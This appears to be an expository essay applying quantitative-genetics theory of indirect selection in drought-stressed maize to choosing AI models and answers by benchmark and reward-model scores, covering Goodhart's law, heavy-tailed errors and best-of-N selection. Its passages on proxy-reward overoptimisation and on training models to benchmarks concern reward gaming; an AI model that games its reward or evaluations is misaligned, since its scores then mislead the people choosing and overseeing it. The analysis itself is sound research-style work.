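# Indirect selection in plant breeding as a model for choosing AI systems by proxy evaluation scores

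## Selecting on a stand-in measure in breeding and in AI

Indirect selection means choosing plants or animals on one trait to improve another. Breeders use it when the trait they want to improve, the target trait, is hard to measure. They measure a secondary trait that tends to go with it and keep the plants that do well on that. They can predict the resulting gain or loss in the target trait with quantitative genetics, the branch of genetics that deals with traits that vary by degree, such as height or yield.

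Developers and buyers of AI systems are in a similar position. They want a model that performs well in real use, and they often choose it by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a marking scheme. The breeders' theory was developed for sexually reproducing organisms, so it is an open question how much of it applies to AI models.

### Two decisions

A breeder may want maize that still produces grain in a drought. Maize has male flowers in the tassel at the top of the plant and female flowers on the ear lower down. Each future kernel puts out a silk, and pollen has to land on it. Drought at flowering delays the silks but hardly delays the pollen, so the gap between pollen shedding (anthesis) and silk emergence grows. Breeders call this gap the anthesis-silking interval, or ASI. In the trials reported in *Multienvironment multilocus association mapping reveals genomic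 regions for drought-related traits*, drought cut yield by about half and lengthened the ASI by about two days.

Measuring the gap between the appearance of anthers and silks requires no equipment. *Phenotyping maize for adaptation to drought* (Araus, Serret and Edmeades, 2012) describes how an observer checks about 20 plants in each plot at the same time every day. The observer records the dates when half of them show an anther and when half show a silk, then subtracts one from the other. The breeder keeps the lines with short gaps, two or three months before the harvest shows whether the choice was right.

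Stressed plants with late silks often failed to form grain even when researchers put fresh pollen on the silks, so the timing of pollen does not fully explain the failure. Araus and colleagues therefore treat a long gap between pollen shed and silking (ASI) as an outward sign that too little of the plant's growth is going to the ear.

A company that wants a model to write software could compare candidates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering version of the index, Claude Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. The company's choice therefore depends on which score it uses, and neither score measures how well a model works on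 the company's own code.

Epoch has also tried to measure something closer to real use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard for human employees. The same two models tied, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria. Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision. Newer models have not met the employee standard either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models did, including the two at the top of the index.

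### Why breeders measure something else

*Genetic Correlation Genotype by Environment Interaction*, a set of lecture notes from an Australian animal-breeding course (School of Environment and Rural Science), gives three reasons for selecting indirectly. The target trait may be difficult or expensive to measure, such as feed intake; it may appear only late in life; or its heritability may be very low, meaning that little of the measured variation is genetic.

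Yield under drought has all of these problems to some degree. A breeder has to grow whole plots to harvest and control how much water they get. Soil that holds water unevenly adds noise, and lines that do well in one season or place do badly in another. McMillen, Mahama and colleagues (2022), in *Improving drought tolerance in maize*, add that genetic differences in yield shrink under drought. The best evidence for this comes from Bolanos and Edmeades (1997), in *The importance of the anthesis-silking interval in breeding for drought tolerance*, who evaluated 3,509 inbred progenies in 50 yield trials in Mexico. As drought grew more severe, the genetic variance of yield fell and that of the anthesis-silking interval (ASI) rose. ASI, the stand-in, therefore separates the lines better as drought makes their yields harder to tell apart.

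Performance in real use is hard to measure for much the same reasons. Hong and colleagues note that their work tasks take more effort to evaluate than most standard benchmarks. Developers see how a model performs for their customers only after release. A few long tasks graded by people also give noisier results than thousands of short questions with known answers.

A secondary trait has to earn its place, however. Araus and colleagues list six requirements:

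1. It correlates genetically with yield in the target environment, and the link is causal.
2. The environment affects it less than it affects yield, so its heritability is higher.
3. The species has genetic variation for it.
4. It does not go with poor yields when water is plentiful.
5. Breeders can measure it quickly, reliably and more cheaply than yield.
6. They can measure it on single plants or very small plots, preferably without destroying them.

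*In-Season Predictions Using Chlorophyll a Fluorescence for Selecting Agronomic Traits in Maize* adds a deadline: breeders need the measurement by flowering, long before harvest.

McMillen and colleagues find only five suitable traits for maize under drought. The most widely used is the anthesis-silking interval (ASI), and even it barely meets some of the criteria. Its heritability is often only slightly higher than that of yield. Quick visual estimates of each flowering date are off by up to a day, so ASI can be off by two, and Araus and colleagues consider it most valuable when it exceeds three days. ASI is also not especially cheap to measure, and they suspect that counting barren plants at harvest costs less, provided the drought was harsh enough to produce some.

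Many breeders therefore use secondary traits alongside yield. In *Recurrent selection under managed drought stress improves grain yields in tropical maize*, the drought programme of Banziger, Pandey and colleagues selected on an index, a weighted sum of ASI, yield and several other traits. A secondary trait on its own can easily be a worse choice than yield. *Efficiency of secondary traits for improving maize for low-nitrogen target environments* reports that on nitrogen-poor soil, selecting directly on yield beat selecting on any single secondary trait in most experiments.

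The list also applies to benchmarks. A benchmark on which every model scores 98% fails the third requirement because it can't distinguish between the models. The first and fifth requirements conflict. Cheap, automatic marking restricts a benchmark to tasks with answers that a program can check, and Hong and colleagues name this restriction as one reason why scores and performance in real work diverge. Another reason they give is that developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmark. The maize list has no requirement against this because breeders can't train a plant to produce silks early.

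### Where people select AI systems

Selection begins before the main model exists. To choose a training mixture of web text, code and books, a developer can train several small models on different mixtures, compare their benchmark scores, and use the best-scoring mixture for the large, expensive run. This method relies on two stand-ins, the small model for the large one and the benchmark for real use.

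During the large training run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. The last checkpoint is not always the best, so scores help the developer decide which one to keep. Later stages of training produce several nearly finished versions, called release candidates, and the developer picks one to sell.

Buyers then choose among the models of different developers, often after seeing the developers' own scores. OpenAI, for instance, advertised that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, a developer or an outside firm may pick an existing model as the starting point for further training. This last choice looks most like breeding, because the firm uses a descendant of the selected model, whereas a buyer uses the selected model itself.

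### The basic terms

Candidates are the plants, lines, models, checkpoints or outputs that somebody chooses among. A proxy score is an evaluation result that stands in for an AI system's performance in real use.

A measured value is the number the observer records, and the true value is what that number would be without measurement noise. A maize line with a true yield of 3 tonnes per hectare may give 2.6 in one trial because its plot was sandy. A model that can solve 70% of tasks of a given kind may solve only 66 of the 100 in a benchmark.

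Parents do not pass on the whole of their true value, because each offspring gets a random half of each parent's genes, which splits up combinations of genes that worked well together. The part a plant does pass on is its breeding value. Suppose two unrelated plants each have a true yield 1 tonne above the average and a breeding value 0.6 tonnes above it. Their offspring will have a mean yield 0.6 tonnes above the average.

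Heritability is the share of the variance in a measured trait that comes from genetic differences. In the trials of Bolanos and Edmeades, the heritability of yield averaged around 0.6 but fell to about 0.4 where drought made yields very low. These are broad-sense figures, which count all genetic variance, while narrow-sense heritability counts only the variance of breeding values.

The counterpart of broad-sense heritability for AI is reliability, the share of the variance in a proxy score that reflects true differences between models. Suppose the scores of a varied group of models have a variance of 25 squared points, of which 5 are noise. The reliability is 20/25, or 0.8. Checkpoints from a single training run differ much less, so their true variance on the same benchmark might be only 5. With the same amount of noise, the reliability drops to 5/10, or 0.5. Any statement of a benchmark's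 reliability should therefore specify which candidates are being compared.

Genetic correlation is the correlation between the genetic values of two traits, and it can differ from the correlation between their measurements. The School of Environment and Rural Science gives the example of muscle depth and fertility in livestock, which can have no genetic correlation and still rise together because the same surroundings affect both. Good feed, for instance, could raise both. The counterpart for AI is the correlation between, say, models' true ability on a benchmark and their true performance in a law office. Here too, if a single software fault spoils one model's results on two benchmarks, the scores will look more closely related than the abilities are.

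A genetic correlation also depends on conditions. Bolanos and Edmeades found only a weak correlation between ASI and yield in well-watered plots, but it approached −0.6 under severe drought, negative because a short gap goes with a high yield. *Leveraging data from the Genomes-to-Fields Initiative to investigate genotype-by-environment interactions in maize* reports a correlation of about −0.10 in its northern North American trials and close to zero in its southern ones. Selecting on ASI in those trials would have improved yield very little.

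Selection intensity is how far the mean of the selected group lies above the mean of all candidates, in standard deviations of the measure selected on. If a set of models averages 60 on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 5, and those a developer keeps average 68, the intensity is 8/5, or 1.6. For a trait like the anthesis-silking interval (ASI), where a lower value is better, breeders measure how far the selected mean lies below the overall mean. Keeping the best one in a hundred is more intense than keeping the best one in ten. Cheap measures therefore have a further advantage, because they let the selector test more candidates and keep a smaller fraction of them.

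Correlated response is the change in one trait caused by selecting on another. The School of Environment and Rural Science gives the example of a breeder who wants heavier salmon and can select on either weight or length. With a heritability of 0.09 for weight and 0.16 for length, and a genetic correlation of 0.95 between them, theory predicts that selecting on length will increase weight 27% more than selecting on weight itself. If the correlation is 0.15, the predicted weight gain from selecting on length is 80% smaller than from selecting on weight.

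### Selection, training and inheritance

Selection picks among existing candidates without changing them, as when a developer tests eight checkpoints and keeps one. Training changes a candidate by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs. Developers often combine the two, for example by selecting among a model's outputs and then training the model. In one common method, the model produces several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely.

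Selection and training can both raise a score, but the breeders' predictions were made for selection. Maize has no good equivalent of training. The closest is probably irrigation, since watering a plot at flowering would shorten the anthesis-silking interval (ASI) of every plant in it. But the next generation would not inherit the shorter interval, whereas every copy of a trained model keeps the effects of its training.

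Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, distinguishes the change among selected parents from the change among their offspring, and gives an example with two traits. Suppose a breeder keeps plants that average 10 units above the mean on a secondary trait with a heritability of 0.5. The same plants happen to average 5 units above the mean on the target trait, which has a heritability of 0.3. In the next generation, the secondary trait should rise by 5 units. The target may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the genetic correlation between the two traits, so it is wrong to multiply 0.3 by 5 and predict a rise of 1.5 units. If the selected plants were better on the target only because they grew in better soil, their offspring will not inherit that advantage.

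A company that buys a model and runs it unchanged gets all of the model's true value, because nothing has to be passed on to offspring. It only needs the proxy score to correlate with true performance in its own line of work. A developer who trains the selected model further, or merges its weights with those of another model, also needs the advantage to survive the change. Applying a result from plant breeding to AI therefore requires checking whether the result follows from selection alone or also depends on inheritance. If it depends on inheritance, it applies only if AI models have something similar enough to inheritance in plants.

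## Theory of the correlated response

Breeders can predict the result of one round of selection from how strict the selection is, how well the measurements track the genes, and how strongly the trait they select on is genetically correlated with the trait they want to improve. Reproduction enters the calculation at only one step, and that step isn't needed when a company picks a finished model and uses it unchanged. The assumption that true values and errors follow normal distributions causes more trouble when the theory is applied to AI.

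### Direct response

Suppose a breeder selects maize directly on yield. The mean yield of the selected plants exceeds that of all candidates by S, the selection differential. Part of this advantage comes from their breeding values, and the rest comes from luck or gene combinations that the plants can't pass on.

To find the heritable part, draw the line that best predicts breeding value from measured yield. Its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of measured yield, σP². If luck has nothing to do with breeding value, the covariance is simply the variance of breeding values, σA². The slope is then σA²/σP², which is the narrow-sense heritability, h². Offspring have the same mean as their parents' breeding values, so the response R is

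R = h² S

This is the breeder's equation. Selection intensity, i, is S divided by σP, which gives a second form:

R = i h² σP

If a breeder keeps the best tenth of the plants, the selection intensity i is 1.76. When measured yields have a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hectare and a heritability of 0.4, the selected plants average 1.76 tonnes per hectare above the mean and their offspring average 0.70 above it.

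The correlation between a plant's measured value and its breeding value is h, the square root of heritability. Because h also equals σA/σP, the response can also be written as i h σA.

### Correlated response

Now the breeder selects on a secondary trait X to improve a target trait Y. Walsh derives the result in two steps. Selecting on X raises the mean breeding value for X by i hX σAX. Each unit of breeding value for X brings with it, on average, rA σAY/σAX units of breeding value for Y, where rA is the genetic correlation. Multiplying these cancels σAX and leaves i hX rA σAY. Since σAY equals hY σPY, the correlated response is

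CR = i hX hY rA σPY

The product hX hY rA takes the place that h² had in the direct response, and breeders often call it the co-heritability. Dividing the correlated response by the response to direct selection on Y gives the relative efficiency:

CR/R = (iX/iY) × rA × (hX/hY)

The salmon figures follow from this. The heritabilities are 0.16 for length and 0.09 for weight, so their square roots, hX and hY, are 0.4 and 0.3, and the relative efficiency is 0.95 × 0.4/0.3, or 1.27. It is easy to forget the square roots, and using the heritabilities themselves gives 1.69, an advantage of 69% instead of the predicted 27%.

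At equal intensity, selecting on the secondary trait improves the target trait more than direct selection does only if rA exceeds hY/hX. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a secondary trait with a lower heritability than the target can give the larger gain only if the breeder selects on it more strictly.

The anthesis-silking interval (ASI) fails this test by Bolanos and Edmeades's figures. Yield's heritability is about 0.4 under severe drought, so hY is about 0.63, and the correlation between the two traits is about 0.6 in absolute value. ASI would need an hX above 0.63/0.6, or 1.05, and no trait can have an hX above 1. The calculation is rough because the heritabilities are broad-sense, but the margin isn't small. If ASI had a heritability of 0.5, its relative efficiency would be 0.67. A breeder who selects one line in 10 on yield would have to select about one in 85 on ASI to get the same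 gain in yield.

Breeders can sometimes easily select more intensely on a proxy trait than on the target. Walsh gives the example of a target that shows in only one sex, such as milk yield, and a proxy that breeders can measure in both.

The formula also covers one trait measured in two places. Walsh treats yield at a regional breeding centre and yield on a subsistence farm as two correlated traits. Selection at the centre improves farm yields more than selection on the farm does if iX rA hX exceeds iY hY, where X is yield at the centre and Y is yield on the farm. The centre may have even soil and room for more lines, but these advantages help only if the lines that do well there also tend to do well on the farm. A developer who tests coding models on small, tidy programs faces the same trade-off when customers have large, untidy ones.

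### One choice from a fixed set

A wheat breeder who picks one of ten finished lines that breed true doesn't need to predict any offspring of a cross. The farmer gets the line itself. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, notes that the equation for the response is the same when organisms reproduce asexually. A company that picks one of ten models is in the wheat breeder's position, and its expected gain is

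gain = i × (correlation of true values) × √(reliability of the proxy) × (standard deviation of the target's true values)

This is the expression i hX rA σAY with AI quantities substituted. The square root of reliability replaces hX. The spread of true values replaces σAY, the spread of breeding values, because the company gets the model's whole true value.

When the selector keeps only the best of n candidates, i is the expected value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three candidates and 1.54 for ten.

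Suppose the company can use a benchmark with a reliability of 0.6, and true ability on the benchmark correlates at 0.7 with true performance in the company's work. It could instead try the models directly on that work, but only in a short trial with a reliability of 0.25. The gains below are in standard deviations of the target's true values.

| Test | Models tested | Intensity | Correlation of score with target's true value | Expected gain |
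|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 10 | 1.54 | 0.7 × √0.6 = 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Direct trial | 10 | 1.54 | √0.25 = 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Direct trial | 3 | 0.85 | √0.25 = 0.50 | 0.42 |

If the models' true success rates on the company's work have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the gains are 3.3, 3.1 and 1.7 points. Selecting with a perfect test of all ten models would give a gain of 6.2 points.

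The benchmark is only slightly better than a direct trial of all ten models, and it loses that advantage if the true correlation is below about 0.65. It is better than a direct trial of only three models if the true correlation is above about 0.36. In practice, most of the benchmark's advantage probably comes from being cheap enough to run on every candidate.

Adding questions to the benchmark can raise its reliability to at most 1, where selecting on it would gain 1.54 × 0.7, or 1.08 standard deviations. Running the direct trial four times on each model, with independent errors, would raise its reliability from 0.25 to 0.57 and its gain to 1.16 standard deviations. A company that can run four trials per model should prefer the direct trial to any version of the benchmark, or weight the two together in an index.

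With only ten trials available, testing ten models once each gives a slightly larger gain (0.77) than testing five models twice each (0.74).

### Raw correlations

The formula requires the correlation between true values, which nobody observes. The company has two columns of scores, and the correlation between those can be too low or too high. Walsh splits the raw correlation rP into a genetic part and a part due to everything else:

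rP = rA hX hY + rE √((1 − hX²)(1 − hY²))

Here rE is the correlation between the parts of the two measurements that do not come from breeding values. For AI models it is the correlation between the errors in the two scores.

The benchmark and the direct trial in the earlier example have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.25. If their errors are independent and the true correlation is 0.7, the raw correlation is 0.7 × 0.77 × 0.5, or 0.27. If the true correlation is zero but the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the raw correlation is 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.75), which is also 0.27. Choosing by the benchmark gains 0.83 standard deviations in the first case and nothing in the second, but the company cannot tell from the scores alone which case it is in.

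In a maize trial, the shared error often comes from the plot, since a sandy patch that dries out early both delays silking and reduces yield. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Cross Validation with Multi-trait Genomic Prediction Methods* raises the same issue for breeders who predict a plant's genetic value partly from DNA markers. The usefulness of a secondary trait to these breeders depends on whether its correlation with the target trait has genetic causes.

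The problem is worst when one of the measurements is noisy. Walsh notes that if either trait has a low heritability, the non-genetic part dominates the raw correlation. This matters for AI because the measurement closest to real use is usually the noisy one. In practice, however, raw and genetic correlations often have the same sign and a similar size.

Breeders can avoid measuring both traits in the same plot by comparing trait X in parents with trait Y in their offspring, which grow somewhere else or in another year. Walsh gives an estimator of this kind. With AI models it's simpler, because the company can run the same model twice. It should run the benchmark and the trial separately, then divide the raw correlation by the product of the square roots of their reliabilities. If the errors are independent, 0.27/(0.77 × 0.5) recovers the true correlation of 0.7.

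Separate runs don't remove every shared error. If the same grading program marks both tests and gives longer answers higher scores, a model that writes long answers will score well on both in every run. Because the grader's bias recurs, it will look like a true difference between models. Only a different grader, or a result that needs no grader, can reveal the bias.

### The best score is too high

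The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures. Two of them, regressional and extremal Goodhart, can arise from selection alone. Causal Goodhart involves someone intervening in the system, and adversarial Goodhart involves someone working towards a different goal.

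Regressional Goodhart means that selecting for a high proxy score also selects for a large gap between the proxy and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus normal noise, and the breeder's equation describes a measured trait the same way. Suppose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.6. The highest-scoring of ten models will score about 7.7 points above the average. About 4.6 of those points reflect ability, and the other 3.1 are luck that a second run would not repeat.

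This happens with any inexact measure. The model with the top score is still the best bet, so this does little harm unless the company plans on getting the 7.7 points.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) recommends a Bayes estimate, which moves each score towards typical values, and moves noisier scores further. When true values and noise are normally distributed and every score is equally noisy, this corrects the forecast but does not change the ranking. With other kinds of noise, it can also improve the choice. In the paper's example, true values have a variance of 1 and the measurement adds or subtracts exactly 10 at random. A score of −8 then almost certainly means a true value of 2, while a score of 11 means a true value of 1, so the option with the lower score is better. Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute, however, and they are only as good as the assumptions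 about the noise.

### Stricter selection with normal distributions

If true values and errors are jointly normal, and the proxy has a positive correlation with the target, stricter selection always helps. The intensity is 2.51 for the best of a hundred candidates, 3.24 for the best of a thousand and 4.86 for the best of a million. With the benchmark in the example, the expected gain goes from 0.83 standard deviations with ten candidates to 1.36, 1.76 and 2.64. Growth is slow, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, but in a single round it never stops. (Over many generations, breeders also have to reckon with selection using up the genetic variance.)

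The benchmark score has a correlation of 0.54 with the target across all candidates, but only 0.26 among the top tenth by score, because those candidates have similar scores and differ mainly in other ways. Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision, although someone who looks only at leading models could conclude that the benchmark has stopped working.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign Goodhart: the correlation among the selected candidates goes to zero while the goal keeps rising. They prove it for a normal goal and a normal gap between proxy and goal, even if the two are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the gap. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the mean of the goal approaches

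m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the gap and c their covariance. When c is zero, the fraction is a/(a + b), which is the heritability, and the result is the breeder's equation again.

Normality is hard to check because measured values can look normal when the true values behind them are not. Houchmandzadeh simulated a million individuals whose breeding values came from two overlapping groups, added normal environmental noise, and selected those above a threshold. The ratio of response to selection differential, which should always equal the heritability (h²), changed with the threshold. Houchmandzadeh also proved that only special pairs of distributions make the response proportional to the selection differential under every selection scheme, and that the constant of proportionality is h² only if both distributions are normal.

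A company's shortlist could easily contain two groups as well, such as a few large, expensive models and several small, cheap ones. The benchmark may separate the groups very reliably but rank the large models poorly. A gain computed from its overall reliability would then be wrong for a choice among the large models.

### Heavy-tailed gaps

Larger failures depend on how often the gap between proxy and goal is extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap. For most of their results, they assume that ξ is independent of G. They then examine how G changes as the selector raises the minimum accepted value of M.

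Suppose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the selector sets a passing mark above 1. Every candidate then needs a score above its true value to pass, but the best candidate needs a smaller gap between the two than the worst. The table gives the ratio of their chances of passing for three distributions of the gap.

| Distribution of the gap | Passing mark 2 | Passing mark 4 | Passing mark 6 |
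|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7.0 | 43 | 290 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x falls as x^−2.5 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

If the gap is normally distributed, raising the mark increasingly favours the best candidate. If it is exponentially distributed, the ratio between candidates' chances of passing stays the same however high the mark is, so the mean true value of those who pass levels off, at 0.58 for a gap with a mean of 1 and at 0.90 for a mean of 0.1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, because further selection is useless but does no damage.

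The power law is different because very large gaps are not much rarer than large ones. As the mark rises, the ratio falls towards 1, so a high true value hardly improves a candidate's chance of passing. The mean true value of those who pass rises at first, then falls back towards 0.5, the value that random choice would give. Past the peak, stricter selection lowers this mean, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong Goodhart. The correlation between measure and goal also turns negative among the candidates who pass. Weaker candidates need a larger gap to pass, and under a power law, candidates who need a larger gap overshoot the mark by more.

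Majka and El-Mhamdi use stricter definitions, reserving "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum and counting a return to the average as "weak."

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar contrast for goals with no upper limit. If the error is independent of the goal and has a tail that shrinks faster than any exponential, raising the selection threshold improves the goal without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the gain over the average goes to zero as the threshold rises.

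A heavy tail in the goal can reverse the result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both the goal and the gap follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among top candidates goes to 1. An extreme score then most likely comes from an extremely good candidate. This could matter where a few candidates are worth far more than the rest, as may be true of research ideas.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for how strict selection can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, the selector should keep at least the top 49%, and with 0.99 at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are far too cautious as general advice. The benchmark in the ten-model example has a correlation of 0.54 with the target, so the rule would allow no selection, although selecting on the benchmark gains 0.83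 standard deviations in the target under normality. Even in one of their own examples, with power laws for both goal and gap, harm starts only when the selector keeps about one candidate in four million, whereas the rule would set the limit at one in 256.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation algorithm shows that the candidate with the highest score on a measure can do very badly on the true goal, even when the two are strongly correlated. They drew 100,000 versions of an algorithm that learns what content a user likes. The measure used to choose among them assumed that users are less easily hooked by past content than they really are. Its correlation with the true goal was 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the version with the highest measure scored 986. They designed the example to demonstrate this failure, so it doesn't show how often the failure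 happens.

### Selecting among a model's answers

A developer can also select among the outputs of a single model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The scorer is usually a reward model, which developers train to predict how people would rate an answer. N can be in the hundreds, so extreme scores matter more than they do in a choice among ten models.

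*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of choosing the highest-scoring of N answers depends on a single curve, the average true quality of answers at each rank of the reward model's scores. When N is 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still pick poor ones if its very highest scores are inaccurate.

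Gui and colleagues find the same pattern as in the table of passing marks when the goal has an upper limit and the errors are independent. Quality keeps rising under normal errors, levels off under errors with exponential tails (the Laplace distribution), and returns to the average under errors with heavier tails. A higher correlation between score and quality delays the downturn but does not prevent it. In their simulations, which used up to 512 answers, very heavy-tailed errors caused a downturn at all six levels of correlation tested. When the tails were only slightly heavier than those of a normal distribution, quality was still rising at 512 answers, though their theory predicts that it would eventually fall with more.

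*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) is more reassuring about best-of-N. It shows that when the reward's tail is lighter than any power law, even if it is heavier than exponential, the reward of the chosen answer can grow only as a power of the logarithm of N. Best-of-N therefore avoids the severe failure in which a system receives enormous reward for no real improvement. Training can fail in that way because it can push a model towards answers it would almost never produce by chance. This result is compatible with that of Gui and colleagues, who predict a return to the average for some of the same distributions, because a limit on the proxy reward doesn't guarantee that true quality rises with it.

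### Uneven noise

Even normally distributed errors can cause harm if they are larger for some candidates than for others. Suppose scores vary more for poor answers than for good ones. Most good answers will still outscore most poor ones, but the highest scores will go to poor answers. Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the quality of the chosen answer approaches the level whose scores vary most, which can be worse than a random pick. In one simulation where quality began to fall as N grew, the proxy's rank accuracy was still 0.83.

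This doesn't contradict the result for joint normality, which requires the noise to have the same spread at every true value.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the trouble begins when answers are simply right or wrong. Let right answers have scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers μw and σw. The highest of n scores lies at roughly the mean plus σ√(2 ln n). If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up when n is about

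n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. If that standard deviation is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. The formula gives only the order of magnitude of the best n, but that is enough to show that a small error in estimating the spread changes the result greatly.

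El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which stricter selection on the proxy drives the goal towards minus infinity. The gap between proxy and goal has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is lower. Checking only the mean and variance of the gap would therefore not reveal the problem.

A lighter-tailed gap can make selection more harmful when the goal and the gap depend on each other. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large gaps occur with low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum faster when the gap has a lighter tail.

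### Leaving the familiar range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates into a range where the proxy relates to the goal differently than it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The selector may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line to a curved relationship, and the error becomes large only at extreme values. Or the relationship itself may change. In their example, an instrument reads too low when the wind speed exceeds its design limit, so readings near that limit no longer predict wind damage in the usual way.

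ASI may have a limit of this sort. Araus and colleagues consider it most valuable when it exceeds three days, so a breeder who has already reduced it to one day can expect less from reducing it further. Benchmarks also have a limit. If 2% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model can score above 98% only by giving some of the same wrong answers.

A heavy-tailed gap falls between regressional and extremal Goodhart. The mechanism is regressional, because the selector picks luck along with merit and nothing about the candidates changes at the top. But the effect looks extremal, because a correlation that held among ordinary candidates disappears or reverses among the best. Demski and Garrabrant liken the difference between the two forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. By that standard, a heavy tail is an extremal failure whenever the selector has had too few top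 candidates to observe it.

### Finding the limit in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't locate the point where optimisation turns harmful before they reach it. It treats strong Goodhart as the plausible default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, and calls for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. The paper is mainly about training, which can take optimisation much further than choosing among existing candidates can.

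For selection, the first part of the argument is partly right. Gui and colleagues prove that testing a finite set of candidates cannot rule out a downturn in quality for larger sets. A developer can still look for a downturn within the tested set by checking the true quality of a sample of answers, finding the number of candidates at which quality peaks, and testing that limit on answers not used to set it. Plotting how quickly wrong answers become rarer at higher scores also helps identify the type of tail.

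Having few candidates also limits the damage. A bound from Gui and colleagues implies that a flaw confined to the top 1% of scores can change the expected result of choosing the top scorer among 10 candidates by at most 10% of the range between the worst and best possible outcomes. With 500 candidates, the limit is 99%. A buyer choosing among ten models therefore has much less to fear from rare flaws than a developer searching through hundreds of outputs, but should still worry about a flaw that affects one model in ten.

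There is some mostly encouraging evidence about which tails occur in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores were mostly close to normal, including on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. One of the models gave ambiguous results on random strings of text. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed. The reassuring theorem from Kwa and colleagues also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which they think is probably not the case.

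Gui and colleagues also knew the true quality of the answers, because they used tasks with checkable results. They tested five such tasks, using answers from four models scored by a range of reward models. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. Each question had 32 answers, so the results don't show what would happen if a developer picked the best of ten thousand.

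## Theory of the selection index

A company choosing among AI models usually has several scores for each, just as a breeder has measurements of several traits for each plant. A selection index weights the measurements and adds them up, and the selector keeps the candidates with the highest totals. The theory gives the weights that maximize expected gain, provided the selector knows how strongly each measurement correlates with the target. For AI models, these correlations are usually unknown.

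### The Smith–Hazel weights

Breeders combined traits into an index before anyone had worked out how best to weight them. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) describes an early index by Pearl and Surface whose weights were arbitrary. Smith derived the best weights for plant lines in 1936, and Hazel did the same for livestock in 1943.

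Let g be the list of a candidate's true values for the traits that matter to the breeder, and let a be the list of what one more unit of each trait is worth, called its economic value. The candidate's merit is H = a′g, the sum of each true value times its economic value. In breeding, g contains breeding values, but for a model that a company will run unchanged, it contains the whole true values.

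Nobody observes H. The breeder has a list of measurements x, and forms the index I = b′x, where b is the list of weights to find. Two matrices connect the measurements to the merit:

- P holds the variances of the measurements and the covariances between them.
- G holds the covariance of each measurement with the true value of each trait that matters. It has one row per measurement and one column per trait.

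The variance of the index is then b′Pb, and its covariance with merit is b′Ga. With selection intensity i, the expected gain in merit is

R = i × b′Ga / √(b′Pb)

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives Pb × (b′Ga / b′Pb) = Ga. The fraction in brackets is a single number, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so it can be set to 1. That leaves Pb = Ga, or

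b = P⁻¹Ga

Pb contains the covariance of each measurement with the index, and Ga contains its covariance with merit. The best weights make these two covariances equal for every measurement. If a measurement covaried more with merit than with the index, the breeder could gain by raising that measurement's weight. When the traits are unrelated, each trait's weight is its economic value times its heritability.

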